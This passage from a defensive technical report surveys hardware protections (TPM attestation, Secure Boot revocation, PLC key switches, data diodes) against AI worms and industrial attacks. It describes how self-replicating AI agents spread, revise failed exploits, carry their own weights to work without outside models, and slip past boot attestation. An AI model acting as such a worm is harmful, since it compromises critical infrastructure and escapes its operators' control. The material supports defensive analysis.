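The random number prevents a computer from replaying an old clean report. The verifier also needs a record of which TPM belongs to which computer, or an infected machine could forward the challenge to a clean one and return that machine's answer. Organisations usually register each TPM's identity when they install the machine.

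Belani (2026), in *How Hardware-Level Security Enhances Operational Visibility and Resilience*, lists three possible responses to a failed check: isolating the server, refusing to let it join a cluster, and keeping sensitive work off it. All three need another system to carry them out, such as a network switch or the software that assigns jobs to servers. That system must also be out of the worm's reach, since an intruder who controls the verifier can approve every machine.

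Without a verifier, measured boot does not stop an altered boot loader from running. The TPM records the loader accurately, but the next restart erases that record from the registers. Windows 11 requires a TPM, so most recent PCs can produce a signed report. But a TPM does not send anything by itself, so the number of TPMs in use is a poor guide to how many networks would isolate an infected machine.

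Disk encryption is a partial exception, since the TPM can enforce the check locally. Microsoft's BitLocker can have the TPM release the disk key only when the registers hold the expected values. If the start-up has been altered, the disk stays locked until someone enters a recovery key. This protects the data on the disk but does not alert the rest of the network.

Legitimate changes can also cause a failed check. Every update to the firmware, boot loader or kernel produces a new hash, and a verifier with an outdated list of accepted hashes would isolate healthy machines. Isolating an operator's workstation in a plant could disrupt production. Administrators may therefore set the verifier only to send alerts, in which case a worm could keep spreading until someone reads them.

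### What the boot record leaves out

The start-up registers describe the machine's most recent boot. If a server has run for three months, an hourly challenge returns the same measurements every time. The random number proves that the report is new, but not that the machine is still clean. Belani promises "proof that it hasn't quietly drifted into an untrusted state", which a boot record cannot provide. Linux can also measure programs as it opens them, but the verifier then needs a far longer list of reference values, and code that an intruder injects into a running program may leave no entry.

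This gap matters for AI worms. The copies in the Toronto and Cambridge experiment ran as ordinary software on machines that had already started, so boot attestation would probably have passed every host the worm infected. The same applies to a worm that exists only in memory.

The record doesn't show the use of stolen passwords either, because an agent that logs in normally doesn't change the start-up software. A service can still use attestation to limit where stolen passwords work, by accepting logins only from registered machines with clean reports. A stolen password then fails from the attacker's own computer, but it still works from an employee's computer that the attacker took over after it started.

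A valid signature shows who approved the software, but not that it is free of faults. Binarly (2026) converted compiled programs back into C and counted 7.1 million lines in a laptop's UEFI firmware, against 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel. Such conversions are rough, but firmware of that size is bound to contain mistakes. PixieFail, which Binarly's presentation cites, is a set of nine flaws in the network code of EDK II, an open-source base for much UEFI firmware. Some could let an attacker on the local network run code on a machine that boots over the network, before its operating system loads. Firmware updates from each manufacturer fix the flaws, and machines that never boot over the network are not exposed.

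### BlackLotus and the speed of revocation

BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system. It bypassed Secure Boot on Windows machines by using older versions of the Windows Boot Manager that had a known flaw but still carried a valid Microsoft signature. Installing the corrected version did not prevent this, because an intruder could put an old one back. BlackLotus was stored on the disk, so unlike LoJax it could not survive a disk replacement.

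According to Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), the attacker first needs administrative or physical access. An AI worm could gain such access, as the Toronto and Cambridge worm did on most of its targets.

The fix is to revoke the old boot managers by adding them to the firmware's rejection list. Microsoft released its first measures in May 2023 and tried to list the vulnerable versions one by one. In April 2024 it switched to a more reliable method, an option to reject the 2011 certificate used to sign them all. In July 2024 it added a minimum version number, stored in the firmware, below which a boot manager will not run. These measures were all still optional in August 2026. Microsoft had set no date for making them compulsory but had promised at least six months' notice.

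The delay has practical reasons. Once the owner of a machine revokes the old certificate, they cannot reverse the change while Secure Boot stays on, even by reformatting the disk. Old recovery drives and USB installers stop working. Microsoft singles out servers that start other computers over the network, because administrators cannot update the boot files on such a server until every machine it serves has the new certificate. Firmware has also caused problems. Certain HP machines needed an update first, Microsoft blocked the change on devices with Qualcomm firmware, and some VMware virtual machines would not start afterwards. Anyone running a hospital or a power station would want to test the change carefully, and the old boot managers will still work on their machines during that testing.

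Remote attestation can close part of the gap. Secure Boot checks whether an acceptable party signed the software, so it accepts an old boot manager with a valid signature. Measured boot records a hash that identifies the exact software, so a verifier will notice the old boot manager if administrators have removed old versions from the reference list.

Linux had a similar problem in 2020 with BootHole, a memory error in the code GRUB2 uses to read its configuration file. GRUB2 was signed but the configuration file was not, so an intruder could exploit the flaw by changing the file. Revoking each faulty copy of GRUB2 by its hash uses up limited space in the firmware. Linux developers have since added a system called SBAT, which gives each component a generation number. The shim can then use a single entry to refuse every version below a given number.

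### Platform keys that were not secret

Anyone who has the private half of a PC's platform key can change its Secure Boot lists so that the firmware accepts software they have signed. In 2024 Binarly reported that many manufacturers had shipped PCs with test keys from a firmware supplier, some labelled as unfit for use, and that at least one of these keys had leaked. Binarly called the problem PKfail. Security Boulevard's *UEFI firmware* reports that more than 800 models were affected, from makers including HP, Lenovo, Dell, Intel, Acer and Gigabyte.

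Poor key management caused the problem, and the fix is a firmware update with a new platform key. Adding an entry to the rejection list is not enough, because anyone with the leaked platform key can authorise its removal. Owners therefore depend on the manufacturer, and an unsupported model may never receive the new key. An intruder would still need high privileges on the machine before using the leaked key.

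### Published weaknesses in TPMs

Attestation depends on the TPM recording measurements correctly and keeping its signing key secret. Researchers have found faults in both functions.

| Published | Fault and affected equipment | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (ROCA) | Poor key generation in Infineon chips | An attacker can calculate some private keys from the public ones | Firmware update, then new keys |
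| 2018 | Errors in how some PCs handle the TPM during sleep | Malware can reset the registers and submit false measurements | Firmware updates from PC makers |
| 2019 (TPM-FAIL) | Signing time varied with the secret key in Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs | An attacker can recover the key by timing many signatures | Updates from both makers |
| 2023 | Memory errors in the reference code for TPM 2.0 | An attacker with access to the TPM may read or overwrite its data | Firmware updates |
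| 2023 (faulTPM) | AMD's processor-based TPM was open to voltage faults | Someone with hours of physical access can extract its secrets | No full repair by update; a separate passphrase protects encrypted disks |

A worm that obtained the key for signing reports could make an infected machine pass every check. Updating the TPM may not be enough, as the ROCA repair shows. Keys that the faulty chip made before the update stay weak, so the owner must replace them and the verifier must stop accepting the old ones. A verifier should also know which TPM model and firmware version each machine has. The attack on AMD's TPM is less relevant to worms, because it needs physical access.

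### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

The certificates that Secure Boot had relied on for 15 years expired in 2026. The certificate that authorises changes to the firmware's lists expired on 24 June, according to a Microsoft notice republished by the IT company itelio. The certificate for other companies' boot loaders was due to expire the same month, and the one for the Windows boot manager in October. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported on 24 October that the last certificate had expired.

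Microsoft issued replacement certificates in 2023 that last until 2038. Two of them replace a single old certificate, with one for boot loaders and the other for the firmware on add-in cards. A server that needs a graphics card's firmware at start-up can therefore trust that firmware without also accepting every boot loader that Microsoft has signed for other companies.

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that PCs without the replacement certificates still start and install ordinary Windows updates. However, they cannot install anything new for the early part of start-up, including boot manager fixes and additions to the rejection list. The expiry did not close the hole that BlackLotus used, because it revoked nothing and the machines still start with boot managers signed under the old certificate.

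The replacement went best on ordinary home computers. In January 2026, Microsoft began sending the certificates with its monthly updates to devices it considered ready. The June update extended this to most supported consumer PCs for which Microsoft has diagnostic data, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026). Progress inside organisations is harder to judge. In February, an administrator, Anton Dobschensky, wrote in a question session listed by Poulsen (2026) that about half of the devices he managed were up to date, but this describes only one network, more than four months before the first expiry. Microsoft's log of the rollout lists dates and guidance but not the share of devices updated.

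Several groups of machines needed extra work or missed out:

- Administrators of Windows Server have to apply the certificates manually, as Windows Report's *Microsoft Explains What Happens if PCs Miss June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline* explains.
- Windows versions that no longer get updates receive nothing unless the owner has joined the extended support programme, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*.
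- A company firewall may block the diagnostic data that Microsoft uses to select devices. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* makes the customer responsible in the end.
- In July Microsoft blocked the update on some PCs where it failed. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, describes these as older devices that cannot get updates through their manufacturer.

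Microsoft (2026) calls the result for such machines a gradual loss of security, not an immediate risk, because Secure Boot still blocks the threats already on its list. That assessment is fair for a single home PC. But any boot flaw found from now on may stay exploitable on these machines for as long as they run, and industrial sites tend to keep computers for a long time.

### AI searches for boot-loader flaws

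Boot loaders are a promising place to look for mistakes because they run before the operating system and lack many of its defences against memory errors. The boot loader GRUB2 also has a lot of code for reading images, fonts, network traffic and disk formats. In work published in 2025, Microsoft searched this code with its AI assistant Security Copilot, conventional analysis tools and manual review.

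The assistant suggested concentrating on networking, disk formats and signature checks, and the team chose disk formats. When the team asked for the five most pressing problems in one part of the code, the assistant returned three false alarms, one flaw that could not be exploited and one that could. The exploitable flaw was an integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for its storage and wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory. The team then used the assistant to look for the same pattern elsewhere. Because open-source projects copy code from one another, the search led to U-Boot and Barebox, two boot loaders for embedded devices.

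Microsoft disclosed 20 flaws: 11 in GRUB2, 4 in U-Boot and 5 in Barebox. The GRUB2 flaws could let an intruder bypass Secure Boot. Exploiting the others would probably require physical access to the device. The maintainers released fixes on 18 and 19 February 2025, and the GRUB2 maintainers also updated the SBAT data so that shims could refuse older versions. Microsoft estimated that the assistant had saved about a week of work, a modest gain. Only one in five of its suggestions was an exploitable flaw, so people still did much of the checking.

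Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what an AI search would find now. There are few public results for boot loaders in 2026. In *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*, Manoharan (2026) announced in April that Intel would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in hardware and software, but listed none in boot loaders. A 2026 Eclypsium podcast discussed flaws in shims that Microsoft had signed, and why finding flaws is easier than patching them safely.

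AI also produces false reports. In June 2026 a researcher, apparently using an AI assistant, sent Linux security teams an advisory about a supposed bypass of the shim's checks. Solar Designer (2026) wrote in *AI slop "Combined chain advisory"* that, after some discussion, the advisory appeared to have no security relevance. Such reports take up the time of the few people who maintain these programs.

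Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if revocation keeps up. An intruder can get around the GRUB2 patches of February 2025 by bringing an old, unpatched copy, unless the machine refuses to run it. The three years after BlackLotus suggest that revocation is slower than finding flaws.

### Attestation of graphics processors

The record of a normal start-up mainly covers the main processor's software, not the firmware of the GPUs that AI worms use. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation of 2022, can sign a report on their firmware and settings. A verifier then compares the report with reference values from Nvidia. Customers who rent GPUs use these reports to check the hardware before they send it confidential data.

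Cheaper chips may not check their firmware. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) examines Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small devices. The operating system loads the firmware for a controller inside the GPU from an ordinary file, and the GPU does not check for a signature. Researchers had already used an attack called MOLE to show that an intruder with control of the kernel could replace this firmware. The replacement could then copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes a second or quietly change the results of an AI model.

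Hasan proposes having the processor's most privileged software check the manufacturer's signature, refuse older versions and lock the firmware in memory before the GPU uses it. In tests, the prototype rejected altered firmware and added an average of 1.34 milliseconds. The tests ran in software that imitated the chip and assumed that the privileged software had no flaws, so they support the logic of the design but don't show how well it would work on a real device. MOLE is a weak method of persistence because the GPU reloads its firmware from the file each time, and a clean reinstallation replaces that file.

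GPU attestation can show that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but an AI worm does not need to change either. Its model weights are data, and its calculations look like any other AI job, so a captured GPU server could pass attestation while running the worm's model. To prevent this, the operator has to control who may submit work to the GPU and which other machines the server may communicate with.

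## Physical write protection on industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a program and sets its outputs. On many models, a key switch on the front determines whether anyone can change that program over the network. An AI worm cannot turn the key, so the switch is one of the simplest defences once a worm has reached a plant's network. But the protection it gives varies by model, and many sites leave the switch in an unsafe position.

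### What a PLC stores

A PLC's firmware comes from the manufacturer and operates the controller itself. The control logic, a program that engineers write for a particular plant, runs on top of the firmware. The logic might start a pump whenever the water in a tank falls below two metres. The engineers write it on an ordinary computer, called an engineering workstation, and download it to the PLC along with configuration settings. Rockwell Automation, a large American manufacturer, calls this package a project.

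The PLC also holds working data, such as sensor readings, counters and setpoints. Setpoints are the target values that operators choose, which could include the two metres in the example. Working data has to change constantly for the plant to run, so write protection mainly covers the firmware and the control logic.

### What the switch blocks on common models

Many Rockwell controllers have a keyswitch with three positions: RUN, REM (remote) and PROG (program). In RUN, the controller blocks program edits, program downloads and firmware updates, according to Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode*. The programming software cannot take the controller out of this mode, according to the company's *Controller Operation Modes*. In PROG, the control logic stops and engineers can load a new version.

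With the key in REM, software can set the controller's mode. Someone at a workstation can edit the program while the machinery is running, or switch the controller to a mode that accepts a complete new project. Such a controller appears to operators to be working normally. Rockwell Automation therefore recommends turning the key to RUN during normal operation and removing it.

A switch position with the same name can work differently on another make of controller. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, by the industrial security company Dragos, compares Rockwell's switch with that of Triconex safety controllers. In the remote position, a Triconex controller rejects changes to its program but accepts new values for its variables. In the run position, it rejects both unless the control program temporarily allows outside writes.

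Siemens relies more on passwords. Siemens (2023) describes a series of access levels for S7-1500 controllers with firmware up to version 3.0. Newer firmware replaces these levels with individual user accounts. At the "read access" level, nobody can load a program without the password, but operator panels still have access. An owner who also wants to require a password for starting and stopping the controller has to choose a stricter level.

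The S7-1500 has a further lock, which is set on its display. If the lock is set and the mode selector is left in RUN, the controller blocks new logins at the chosen level, even with the correct password. Leaving the selector in RUN without setting the lock does not block them. Some models have buttons instead of a selector, and Siemens' *CPU 1515-2 PN (6ES7515-2AN03-0AB0)* (2022) describes the RUN button only as giving the controller permission to run.

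| Setting | What it blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell key in RUN | Program edits and downloads, firmware updates, mode changes by software | Data exchange with other controllers |
| Rockwell key in REM | Full downloads while the program is running | Live edits, and a change of mode that then allows downloads |
| Triconex key in RUN | Program changes and writes to variables | Writes during periods that the program allows |
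| Triconex key in REMOTE | Program changes | Writes to variables |
| Siemens S7-1500 at "read access" | Program downloads and firmware updates without the password | Access by operator panels; all changes by anyone with the password |
| Siemens S7-1500 display lock, selector in RUN | New logins at the locked level, even with the password | Whatever the other levels allow |

### Switches that firmware reads

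On some PLCs, including Triconex controllers, the mode switch only sends a signal to the firmware and does not interrupt a write circuit. CyberArk's *Anatomy of the Triton Malware Attack* explains that the Triconex firmware accepts new software only when the switch signals that the key is in the program position.

Rockwell Automation calls its keyswitch "a mechanical means" of improving security. The list of functions that the controller refuses in RUN doesn't show whether the switch cuts a circuit or the firmware reads its position, because the list would be the same either way. A buyer who needs hardware-enforced protection should ask the manufacturer how the switch is wired.

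A switch that firmware reads is still much stronger than a password. An AI agent that has taken over an engineering workstation may find the password there or record it when an engineer types it. To get past the switch, the agent needs a flaw in the PLC's firmware or a person to turn the key.

### Triton and the key left in the program position

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton, also known as HatMan or Trisis, against Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. A safety controller shuts down an industrial process when conditions become dangerous. Disabling it removes a protection against accidents but does not directly cause one.

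The malware could install itself only while the key was in the program position, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's team for industrial control systems. The key was in that position at the site, and Dragos concludes that the attack would have failed if the key had been in the run position.

Once the controller had accepted the malware as a new program, the malware used memory errors in the firmware to gain full privileges. The flaws affected one processor model, the 3008, running firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, found in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) that a compromised controller then obeyed the attackers' commands whatever the position of the key. Turning the key back to run would not have shut them out. However, the firmware change existed only in working memory,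 and a full reset removed it.

Schneider Electric recommended upgrading to a newer generation of the controller. It also advised owners to keep controllers in locked cabinets, never leave them in the program position, and set operators' screens to show an alarm whenever the key is in that position.

CyberArk points out that attackers facing a locked controller would have had to wait until someone turned the key for maintenance, or find an accomplice at the site. An AI worm can easily wait. A copy on an engineering workstation could stay there until the next planned change and then alter the program that the engineer downloads to the controller. Keeping the key in the run position limits the danger to a few hours of maintenance, but the workstation has to be free of malware during those hours.

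### The April 2026 advisory on Rockwell controllers

On 7 April 2026 six US agencies warned of continuing attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a group affiliated with Iran had disrupted PLCs in government services, water and energy since at least March. The attackers used the manufacturer's own programming software to connect to Rockwell PLCs that were directly exposed to the internet. They copied project files and altered the data on operators' displays. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money.

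The agencies' first recommendation is to disconnect PLCs from the public internet. For controllers with a physical mode switch, they advise setting the switch to the run position to prevent remote modification. Staff should use the program or remote position only during an update and return the switch to run immediately afterwards. The agencies also recommend keeping tested backups of the control logic offline.

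The advice was practical for the equipment under attack. The advisory names two targeted product lines, CompactLogix and Micro850. In a notice of 20 March, Rockwell Automation (2026) had told owners of both to set the switch to run. That setting would have blocked remote changes to the controllers' programs. It does not protect the operators' screens, however, and would not necessarily have prevented the attackers from copying project files or falsifying displays.

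Attacks on exposed controllers continued into the summer. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* describes changed passwords, boil-water notices and a return to manual operation. Responsibility was uncertain, although some reports pointed to an Iranian group.

### The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers

The second warning of 2026 was *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the NSA wrote with four other US agencies. It reported that attackers were using AI to turn public information about Siemens S7 controllers into attack scripts, which they disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The activity covered every S7 series from the S7-200 to the S7-1500, including safety controllers. The most targeted sectors were critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

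The agencies assess that the attackers were testing techniques against particular controller models and studying plants so that they could disrupt them later. The scripts could write to the controllers as well as read from them, but the advisory reports no physical damage from this campaign.

People used AI to write the scripts, and nothing in the advisory suggests that the scripts copied themselves, so this was not an AI worm. But using AI this way weakens one of the older protections of industrial equipment, which was that few attackers knew how to program for it. The NSA says AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed and helps attackers adapt to defences.

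The advisory recommends installing security patches, blocking access from the internet and setting a password on every S7 controller. It also recommends configuring the controllers' protection levels, such as write protection, and, where appropriate, installing one-way gateways on connections to the historian, the database that records the plant's measurements. These gateways let data leave the plant's network but let nothing back in.

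The two advisories therefore recommend write protection of different strengths. A person has to turn a switch to disable it on a Rockwell controller. The protection levels on a Siemens controller depend mainly on passwords, so a worm that steals the right password can disable them remotely.

### Corrupted firmware in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive.

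Most of the affected farms used Hitachi RTU560 controllers, which pass measurements and commands between a substation and the grid operator. The attackers logged in with default passwords and installed corrupted firmware that made the controllers restart endlessly. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attack did not affect the stability of the Polish grid, and CERT Polska estimates that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have either.

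Hitachi had introduced signed updates in firmware version 13.2.1, but owners had to switch the feature on. Of the four versions in use at the farms, only 13.5.2 was new enough to have it, and no controller that supported it had it enabled. Enabling it would not have fully protected the controllers, because a known flaw let intruders bypass the signature check. Hitachi fixed that flaw in version 13.7.7, which was newer than anything the farms were running.

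A switch that physically blocked firmware writes would have stopped the corrupted version regardless of passwords and signature flaws. But substations like these usually have no staff, so every legitimate update would have required a visit.

Elsewhere, the attackers deleted system files from other controllers and from protection relays, the devices that detect and isolate electrical faults. At least part of the destruction was automated. The attack worked through the devices in order of network address, and if it failed on one, it did not continue to the later addresses in that part of the network. An AI worm that revises failed attacks, as the Toronto and Cambridge worm did, would be less likely to stop after one failure.

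### Passwords turned against the owners

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplied about 50,000 residents. The intruder first broke into a wind farm. From there they crossed a grid operator's private mobile network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. They used this controller as a relay into the plant's network.

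An AI worm running on a larger machine could send its commands through a PLC in the same way, even though the PLC is too small to run the model.

Inside the plant, the intruder stopped three Siemens PLCs and set passwords that prevented the staff from restarting or reprogramming them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. While the intruder was still in the network, the staff began resetting the PLCs to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. The reset erased the PLCs' logs, though, and Siemens could not recover them. The intruder also damaged the controller that had served as the relay so badly that a factory reset could not restore it.

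CERT Polska does not report which protection levels the plant had set beforehand, so it is unclear whether stricter levels would have kept the intruder out. The case does show that when software can configure the protection, an intruder with enough access can use it to lock out the owner. A physical switch can be changed only by someone who can reach the cabinet.

Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* recounts that, after the first Polish report, US agencies advised operators to change default passwords and prepare for OT devices that stop working altogether. The heat plant recovered quickly because it had backups it could load immediately.

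### What a locked controller still permits

Suppose the pump controller from the earlier example is locked and its setpoint is two metres. An intruder who has taken over the operators' panel may be able to lower the setpoint to 20 centimetres. The controller still follows its program, but the pump starts far too late. An engineer who compares the program with a backup will find no difference.

Few plants can block setpoint changes completely, because operators need to make them. Siemens leaves panel access open at the "read access" level, and a Rockwell controller in RUN still exchanges data with other controllers. The run position on a Triconex controller is stricter, which suits a safety system whose values should rarely change.

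An intruder can also falsify the display without touching the controller. If the screen shows a full tank while the real one is emptying, the operators have no reason to intervene. The display runs on a separate computer, which the PLC's switch does not protect.

Engineers can limit the first problem by writing safe ranges into the control logic. For example, the pump program could reject any setpoint below one metre. With the switch set to run, an intruder could remove that limit remotely only by exploiting a flaw in the controller's firmware. These limits do not protect against a false display, so operators also need an independent gauge or a person who looks at the tank.

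### Why sites leave controllers unlocked

In *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode*, Mustard and Ayala (2024) call the keyswitch the most effective way to prevent unauthorised changes to critical controller code, but they say sites routinely leave the key in the program or remote position for the maintenance team's convenience. Otherwise an engineer has to walk to the controller, turn the key, return to the workstation to make the change, and go back to lock the controller again. If the controller is at an unstaffed substation, the engineer may have to make each of those trips by car.

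The NSA warns that owners may not realise their controllers are exposed when a service company has remote access to them. A contractor who maintains equipment at many sites has a strong reason to leave controllers in the remote position, but the owner bears most of the risk.

The switch's design can also encourage this habit. On a Rockwell controller, turning the key from PROG to REM leaves the control logic stopped. Dragos explains that to restart it without the programming software, a technician has to turn the key to RUN and then back to REM. This leaves the controller running and open to changes.

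Dragos recommends an alarm on the operators' screen whenever the key leaves the run position, and notes that this is the second item on a published list of 20 secure programming practices for PLCs. The controller can report the position of its switch, so the alarm needs no extra equipment. However, an intruder who can change the program may be able to disable the alarm, and one who controls the screen can hide it. The alarm is more useful for catching a technician's mistake, such as forgetting to turn the key back, before an intruder discovers the mistake.

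## Data diodes and one-way network links

A key switch protects a controller's program, but an intruder on the network can still falsify displays, change setpoints and move between workstations. A data diode is a network link whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, so even an intruder who controls the computers on both sides cannot reverse the flow. Industrial plants mostly use diodes to send measurements to the office network while blocking commands in the other direction.

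### The optical link

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has two light paths, one in each direction. Each end has a transmitter, which turns data into pulses of light, and a receiver, which turns the pulses back into data. A data diode has only one path, with a transmitter on the sending side and a receiver on the other. Nothing on the receiving side can put light into the fibre, so malware there cannot send a reply through the diode.

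In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) describe a one-way link they built from ordinary network parts. They used two media converters, which connect copper network cable to fibre, and covered the receiving converter's transmitter with electrical tape. Normal network equipment will not start sending until it detects a signal from the other end, so they split the outgoing beam and fed part of it back to the sender. The sender receives only its own light, so this loop does not create a return path.

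### Proxy servers on each side

Most network software needs replies from the machine it sends data to. TCP, the protocol behind web pages and most file transfers, opens each connection with a two-way exchange called a handshake, and the receiver then acknowledges the data as it arrives. Two common industrial protocols, Modbus/TCP and DNP3, depend on TCP. A direct TCP connection across a diode would fail because the reply to the first handshake message could not get back to the sender.

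Diode makers solve this with a proxy server on each side, which stands in for the machine that the other side cannot reach. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes the arrangement. For a reading from a plant's historian (the database of its measurements), it works like this:

1. The historian opens a normal TCP connection to the sending proxy, which completes the handshake and acknowledges the data as the office database would.
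2. The sending proxy repackages the reading in packets that need no reply, usually with the simpler protocol UDP, and sends them across the link.
3. The receiving proxy reassembles the reading and opens its own TCP connection to the office database.
4. The database acknowledges the reading, and the receiving proxy discards the acknowledgement.

The historian therefore gets its acknowledgement before anyone knows whether the reading reached the office. Office staff also can't query the historian, because the link carries no traffic into the plant. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies in six other countries, recommends copying the historian's data one way into a buffer network between the plant and the office. Office systems then query the copy.

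### Diodes, gateways and firewalls

Strictly, a data diode is the one-way hardware, while "unidirectional gateway" usually means a complete product combining this hardware with the two proxies. Usage varies, and *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* treats a diode as a kind of gateway. Some one-way links rely on software alone, as NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) points out, so a buyer needs to know which component enforces the direction, whatever the product is called.

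A firewall can also enforce a one-way rule by forwarding outgoing packets and dropping incoming ones. But a firewall is a computer with connections in both directions, and an intruder who exploits a flaw in it can change its rules. Juniper, Fortinet and Cisco all disclosed serious flaws in their network security products within a few months in late 2015 and early 2016. An administrator can also undo the rule by mistake. According to the joint guidance, a diode cannot be misconfigured to allow two-way traffic.

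The agencies still accept UDP with network rules as the simplest form of one-way flow, and suggest hardware for high-threat or high-risk sites. The AI worms demonstrated in 2026 somewhat strengthen the case for hardware, because an agent that tries many attacks may find a firewall's weak point sooner than a person would.

The guidance also recommends that machines inside the plant open every connection, so that outsiders have nothing to connect to. This is easily confused with one-way traffic, but data flows both ways once an ordinary connection is open. A worm on a plant computer could use that connection to query a language model elsewhere and receive the answers.

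### The cost of having no acknowledgements

TCP repairs losses by repeating whatever the receiver doesn't acknowledge. Across a diode, the sender has to protect the data in advance.

Suppose each packet has a 0.0001 probability of being lost, independently of the others. A transfer of a million packets then loses 100 on average, and the chance that it arrives complete is practically zero. If the sender transmits everything twice, a packet is missing only when both copies are lost, which has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. The average loss falls to 0.01 packets, so about one transfer in a hundred is still incomplete, and the traffic has doubled.

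Error-correcting codes give similar protection for much less traffic. In the simplest kind, the sender adds up the contents of several packets and sends the total as well. For packets containing 5 and 3, it also sends 8. If the 5 is lost, the receiver subtracts 3 from 8 to recover it. One such repair packet can recover any single lost packet in its group. Stronger codes add several repair packets to a group. For example, any 100 packets out of 102 can be enough to reconstruct the original 100.

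| Method | Extra traffic | Average loss per million packets |
|---|---|---|
| Each packet once | None | 100 |
| Each packet twice | 100% | 0.01 |
| One repair packet for every 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Two repair packets for every 100 | 2% | 0.005 |

On this calculation, 2 per cent of well-chosen repair data works better than sending everything twice. Real links are less favourable because losses are not independent. Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data across their link. In their Linux tests, 99.99 per cent of the losses occurred because the receiving program was too slow, so its buffer filled up and the computer discarded whatever arrived next. The missing packets were therefore close together, with up to 80 in a row on Apple computers. Two repair packets cannot fill a gap that long, and if the sender transmits each packet twice, back to back, both copies can fall into the same gap.

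The open-source program lidi adds 2 per cent repair data by default. It delivered 99.29 per cent of 10,000 test transfers intact, and all of them when the researchers raised the repair data to 50 per cent. Their own program, pydiode, uses no error-correcting code. It sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the block, so that a short gap cannot destroy both copies of a packet. All 10,000 of its transfers succeeded, but each took 2.35 seconds, compared with 1.61 for lidi. Netcat, a general tool with no protection against loss, delivered 93.89 per cent intact.

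Sending more slowly did not always help. One simple receiving program succeeded in 99.61 per cent of transfers at full speed but in only 33 per cent when the sender was limited to 500 megabits a second.

These independent measurements are useful, but 10,000 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about three in 10,000. The researchers tested only two types of computer and could not compare their results with commercial products, whose makers publish no reliability data.

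The effect of a lost packet depends on the data. If one tank reading goes missing, the next will soon replace it, but a single missing packet can make a software update unusable. The receiver can detect the damage by checking a hash, but it cannot request another copy over the one-way link. The sender has to resend the file on a schedule, or someone has to request it by another route.

### Outward links

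The direction of a diode depends on what its owner wants to protect. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use diodes to bring data into classified networks without letting secrets out. A power station or waterworks usually points the diode outwards, because its pressure readings are seldom secret but a false command could cause damage.

A one-way link from the plant to the office network keeps a worm in the office from reaching the plant by that route. It doesn't protect the office, since a worm that got into the plant some other way could try to attack the office through the link. The worm's operator could also receive stolen plant data through the link but could not send instructions back the same way.

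A worm that cannot receive replies also cannot use a remote language model. A copy of Guan and colleagues' worm on a plant machine without a GPU could send a question out through the diode but could not receive the answer. A worm that carries its own model avoids this problem. Air and colleagues found that once a copy had its weights, it depended on nothing outside its machine. But those weights cannot enter the plant through an outward link, and the plant must have a computer that can run them.

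An outward diode is also useful during an outbreak elsewhere in the organisation. The joint guidance advises operators to plan how they would isolate a site, and notes that readings can still flow over a diode after staff have cut every other connection. The control room can then keep monitoring a pumping station without leaving it exposed. However, the agencies suggest extra checks that the values stay within expected ranges.

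### Inward links

Plants also need software updates, new schedules and files from suppliers. An inward diode can carry these, but it can also carry malware. Each copy of the Slammer worm of 2003 sent 376-byte UDP packets to random addresses, and a single packet could infect a vulnerable database server. The worm needed no reply, so a diode would not have stopped it if the inward link had passed that packet on to such a server.

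A proxy that accepts only certain types of file would have dropped Slammer's packet, but a malicious file of an accepted type can still exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. The UK NCSC and its partners therefore expect hardware to verify at least the structure of untrusted content before software on the protected side handles it. They do not regard a diode followed by checking software as a full solution.

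An inward one-way link removes much of an AI worm's advantage over a conventional one. From outside, the worm cannot scan the protected machines, read their error messages or see whether an attack has worked. Guan and colleagues' worm failed in more than half its attempts and relied on such feedback to revise them. Without feedback, it would have to send attacks blindly, much as prewritten malware does. A copy that got in could not send questions to an outside model.

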